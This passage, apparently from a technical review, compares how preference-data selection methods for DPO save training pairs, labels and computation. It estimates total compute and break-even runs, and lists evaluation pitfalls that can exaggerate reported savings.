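Active learning saves labels, while rules such as BeeS and Selective DPO save training pairs. Papers describe both as data efficiency, but neither saving guarantees that a project uses less computation overall. Four quantities need separate accounts:

- training pairs, on which DPO updates the policy;
- labels, meaning judgments from people or from an expensive model;
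- generated responses, which make up the candidate pools;
- total computation, including generation, scoring and the training of any selector models.

| Method | Headline saving | Kind of saving | Still needed in full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest implicit reward gaps | 10% of pairs, 34% less time | Training pairs, computation | A label for every pair |
| Selective DPO | 50% of pairs | Training pairs | A label for every pair |
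| BeeS | 10% of pairs, or 25% in iterative DPO | Training pairs | A label and a reward score for every pair |
| Widest margins under a perfect reward model | 20% of pairs | Training pairs | A reward score for every pair |
| Active queries | About half the queries | Labels | Responses for every pair |
| ActiveUltraFeedback | 5,000–10,000 pairs instead of 60,000 | Labels | Responses from 30 models |
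| CRPO | None measured | – | 64 responses per sentence, all scored |

The first three methods choose from pairs that already have labels. If people labeled the pairs, as they did for the 385,000 pairs in SHP, discarding 90% of them saves no annotation work.

None of the headline figures measures a saving in generated responses. The closest evidence comes from the earlier experiments on pool size, where 400 responses per prompt beat five by only one to four points. Accepting that loss to generate one-eightieth as many responses may be a better tradeoff than any of the selection rules offers.

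### Counting the full cost

By a common rule of thumb, the backward pass that updates a model takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass that processes a response. DPO needs a forward and a backward pass through the policy and a forward pass through the reference policy, which is equivalent to about four forward passes per response, or eight per pair. The computation used for selection can then be measured in *full passes*, where one full pass is the computation needed to train once on the whole dataset.

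Selective DPO trains six models on half the data each, which takes three full training passes over the data. Three of these models then score each pair. Including the reference policy's likelihoods, scoring takes eight forward passes per pair, equivalent to one more full training pass. The final run on half the data brings the total to 4.5 passes, compared with one for ordinary DPO. Gao and colleagues estimate that reproducing the method on a 7B model takes about eight H100 GPU-hours, but they don't say whether this includes the six extra models or how long ordinary DPO takes.

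BeeS takes much less computation. Training its 3B selector on 2,000 pairs takes almost no computation compared with training an 8B policy on 61,000. Most of the computation for selection goes to scoring the whole dataset with the selector, its reference policy and an 8B reward model.

The next table shows the same estimate for several cases. The last column shows how many training runs must use the same subset before selection takes no more total computation than training on all the data each time.

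| Method and models | Selection | Training on the subset | Training on all the data | Runs to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective DPO, scoring models the same size as the policy | 4.0 | 0.5 | 1 | 8 |
| Selective DPO, 3B scoring models for a 7B policy | 1.7 | 0.5 | 1 | 4 |
| Smallest gaps, 8B selector for an 8B policy | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| Smallest gaps, 8B selector for a 2B reward model | 2.7 | 0.1 | 1 | 3 |
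| BeeS, 3B selector for an 8B policy, two epochs | 0.5 | 0.2 | 2 | 1 |

These rough figures assume that all responses are equally long and that computation grows in proportion to model size. The smallest-gaps rows also assume that someone else has already trained the selector.

How much computation selection saves depends heavily on the size of the selector. In Qi and colleagues' reward-model experiments, scoring the data with two 8B models probably took more than twice as much computation as training the 2B reward model on all of it. The method saves computation there only if the subset is used several times.

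### When generation dominates

Training on fewer pairs saves less for methods that generate their own responses. For each source sentence, CRPO generates 64 translations with a 7B model and scores each with two 3.5B models, for about 3.1 million scores in total. Generating a translation takes about as much arithmetic as one forward pass, although it is slower because the model generates one token at a time. Generating and scoring the translations for one source sentence therefore takes about as much computation as 128 forward passes through the 7B model, while training on the selected pair takes as much as eight.

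Even if RSO trains on four pairs per sentence and CRPO on one, CRPO uses only 15% less computation in total. A smaller pool would save much more, but Cui and colleagues didn't test one.

The same problem limits BeeS in iterative DPO. Deng and colleagues report that in each round, four A100 GPUs took about 1.5 hours to generate five responses to each of 20,000 prompts and another two hours to score them. Training an 8B model on all of UltraFeedback for two epochs took about nine hours. If training time is proportional to the number of pairs, training on 20,000 pairs would take 2.9 hours and training on 5,000 would take 0.7 hours.

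A round would then take about 6.4 hours with all the pairs and 4.5 with BeeS, allowing 0.3 hours to compute the policy margins. Dropping 75% of the training pairs would save about 30% of the time. No selection rule could save more than 46%, because generation and scoring would still take 3.5 hours.

### The measured saving in time

Qi and colleagues are unusual in timing the whole process. On the Skywork dataset, computing the gaps, selecting 10% of the pairs and training on them with DPO took 83 minutes, compared with 126 minutes for training on the full dataset. The method therefore saved 34% of the time, even though it removed 90% of the pairs.

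If training time is proportional to the number of pairs, the final run took about 13 minutes and selection took the other 70. The estimate in the table implies 63 minutes for selection, so it seems about right.

The measurement excludes the time needed to train the selector, because a suitable model was already available. Training a selector first with a full DPO run would raise the total for a single use to about 209 minutes, compared with 126 for using all the data. The method would then make up the extra time on the second use. The actual selector probably took longer to train than this estimate assumes, because it went through several rounds of DPO on new responses. Training a small selector on 2,000 pairs, as BeeS does, would avoid most of this extra time.

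Training on a random 10% of the pairs would also take only about 13 minutes. On this dataset, a random subset beat the full dataset by about 1.5 points of length-controlled win rate, so the 70 minutes of selection added only about one more point.

### Reusing a selected subset

Selection saves a larger share of the time when one trains on the subset several times, for example to tune the learning rate. With the timings from Skywork, five runs on the selected subset would take about 133 minutes, compared with 630 for five runs on the full dataset. The saving rises from 34% with one run to 79% with five.

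Selection for Selective DPO takes four full passes. Each later training run saves half a pass, so a search over five learning rates saves 2.5. Three more runs, perhaps with other values of β, would bring the savings to four. Using 3B models to rank the pairs for a 7B policy cuts the computation for selection by more than half, with slightly worse results.

Reusing a selected subset across different policies is riskier, because some studies found that the most useful pairs differ between models. Qi and colleagues argue that a selected subset is independent of the model trained on it later, and their subsets did help both a Gemma reward model and a Tulu policy. Still, a subset should at least be compared with a random one before it is used on a new model.

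Iterative DPO can't reuse pairs from one round in the next because each round produces new responses, but it can keep the same selector, as Deng and colleagues did for all three rounds. Likewise, a CRPO subset depends on one policy's likelihoods, but the scored pool is useful for comparing several selection rules.

### What can make a saving look larger than it is

A random subset beat the full dataset in Qi and colleagues' experiments on Skywork, and in Deng and colleagues' experiments on both Reddit summaries and AlpacaEval. This is a warning sign. Random selection doesn't make the data any cleaner, so the training settings probably didn't suit the full dataset.

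One possible cause is the number of updates. With the same number of epochs, the full dataset gives ten times as many updates as a 10% subset, so the policy can move much further from its starting point. The subset may then perform better only because training stops sooner. Gao and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing checkpoints from throughout training.

β matters too. Deng and colleagues used a fixed value of 0.1 for most experiments, but when they lowered it to 0.01 for one model, 3,000 BeeS pairs did about as well as the full dataset of 60,000. They explain that a smaller β lets pairs with wide policy margins keep contributing to training. The share of data one can discard is therefore partly a property of the training settings.

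Evaluation can also exaggerate a saving if the same reward model both selects the pairs and judges the result, or if the judge favours long answers. Length doesn't seem to explain BeeS's lead in iterative DPO, because after three rounds its models wrote slightly shorter answers than the models trained on all the pairs.

Single training runs are another weakness. Deng and colleagues didn't repeat theirs because they consider such experiments "typically costly and relatively robust". Results from Oh and colleagues suggest the experiments are not so robust, at least for small models with a weak judge. In one comparison, active selection had an average win rate of 96.5% and random choice 73.7%, but the standard deviation across the three random-choice runs was 38.7 points. Two runs at 96% and one at 29% would give that average and standard deviation for random choice, so one failed run could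 explain the 23-point lead.

Finally, selection can raise a model's win rate but reduce its general ability. Gao and colleagues also tested their models on six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. For three of the four models, selective DPO averaged 0.8 to 2.1 points lower than ordinary DPO. For Mistral, keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the average from 58.4 to 62.1, above the 60.5 for ordinary DPO.

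The table shows which problems each study guards against. A dash means that the problem doesn't apply.

| Problem | Selective DPO | BeeS | Smallest gaps | CRPO | Active against random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned full-data baseline | Partly | No | No | – | – |
| Unequal numbers of updates | Yes | Against random pairs only | Against random pairs only | In the ablations | Yes |
| Same scorer for selection and evaluation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No |
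| Judge that favours length | Yes | Partly | Yes | – | No |
| Single training run | Partly | No | No | No | Yes |
| Loss of general ability | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |

Selective DPO gets "partly" for tuning because Gao and colleagues tuned ordinary DPO for their training curves but took its benchmark scores from another paper. They also repeated the runs behind the curves but don't report a spread for the benchmark scores. CRPO gets "partly" for its evaluation because Cui and colleagues included metrics they hadn't used for selection, but most were closely related to the reward models.

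### A comparison that would isolate the benefit

To find out what combining reward scores with policy confidence adds, one could train the same model on four sets of pairs:

- the full dataset;
- a random subset;
- a subset of the same size chosen by reward margin alone;
- a subset of the same size chosen by both signals.

Each of the four training sets needs its own learning rate, tuned with equal effort. The random subset shows how much of the effect comes from training on fewer pairs, and the reward-only subset shows whether the policy signal is worth computing. The evaluation should use a judge that wasn't used for selection, correct for response length, and include tests of general ability.

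The comparison should also give each method the same total computation, so faster methods should use the time they save for more training. In the Skywork example, 83 minutes is enough to train on a random 66% of the pairs, which is a fairer comparison for the selected 10% than a random 10%. For Selective DPO, equal computation would allow four full runs of ordinary DPO with different learning rates.

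Comparisons need several random seeds because the leads are often small. If repeated runs have a standard deviation of one point, the difference between two methods' averages has a standard error of 0.8 points with three runs each and 0.5 with eight. Reasonable evidence for a one-point lead would therefore require about eight runs per method.

None of these five studies meets all the conditions. Deng and colleagues include both random and reward-only subsets but train on each only once. Oh and colleagues come closest on the other conditions, using equal numbers of labels and updates and three seeds. However, they have no reward-only subset, and active selection took 20.2 times as long. Matching the number of labels instead of the amount of computation makes sense if people do the labelling. If a reward model can label pairs with little computation, random selection should get the same extra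 time.
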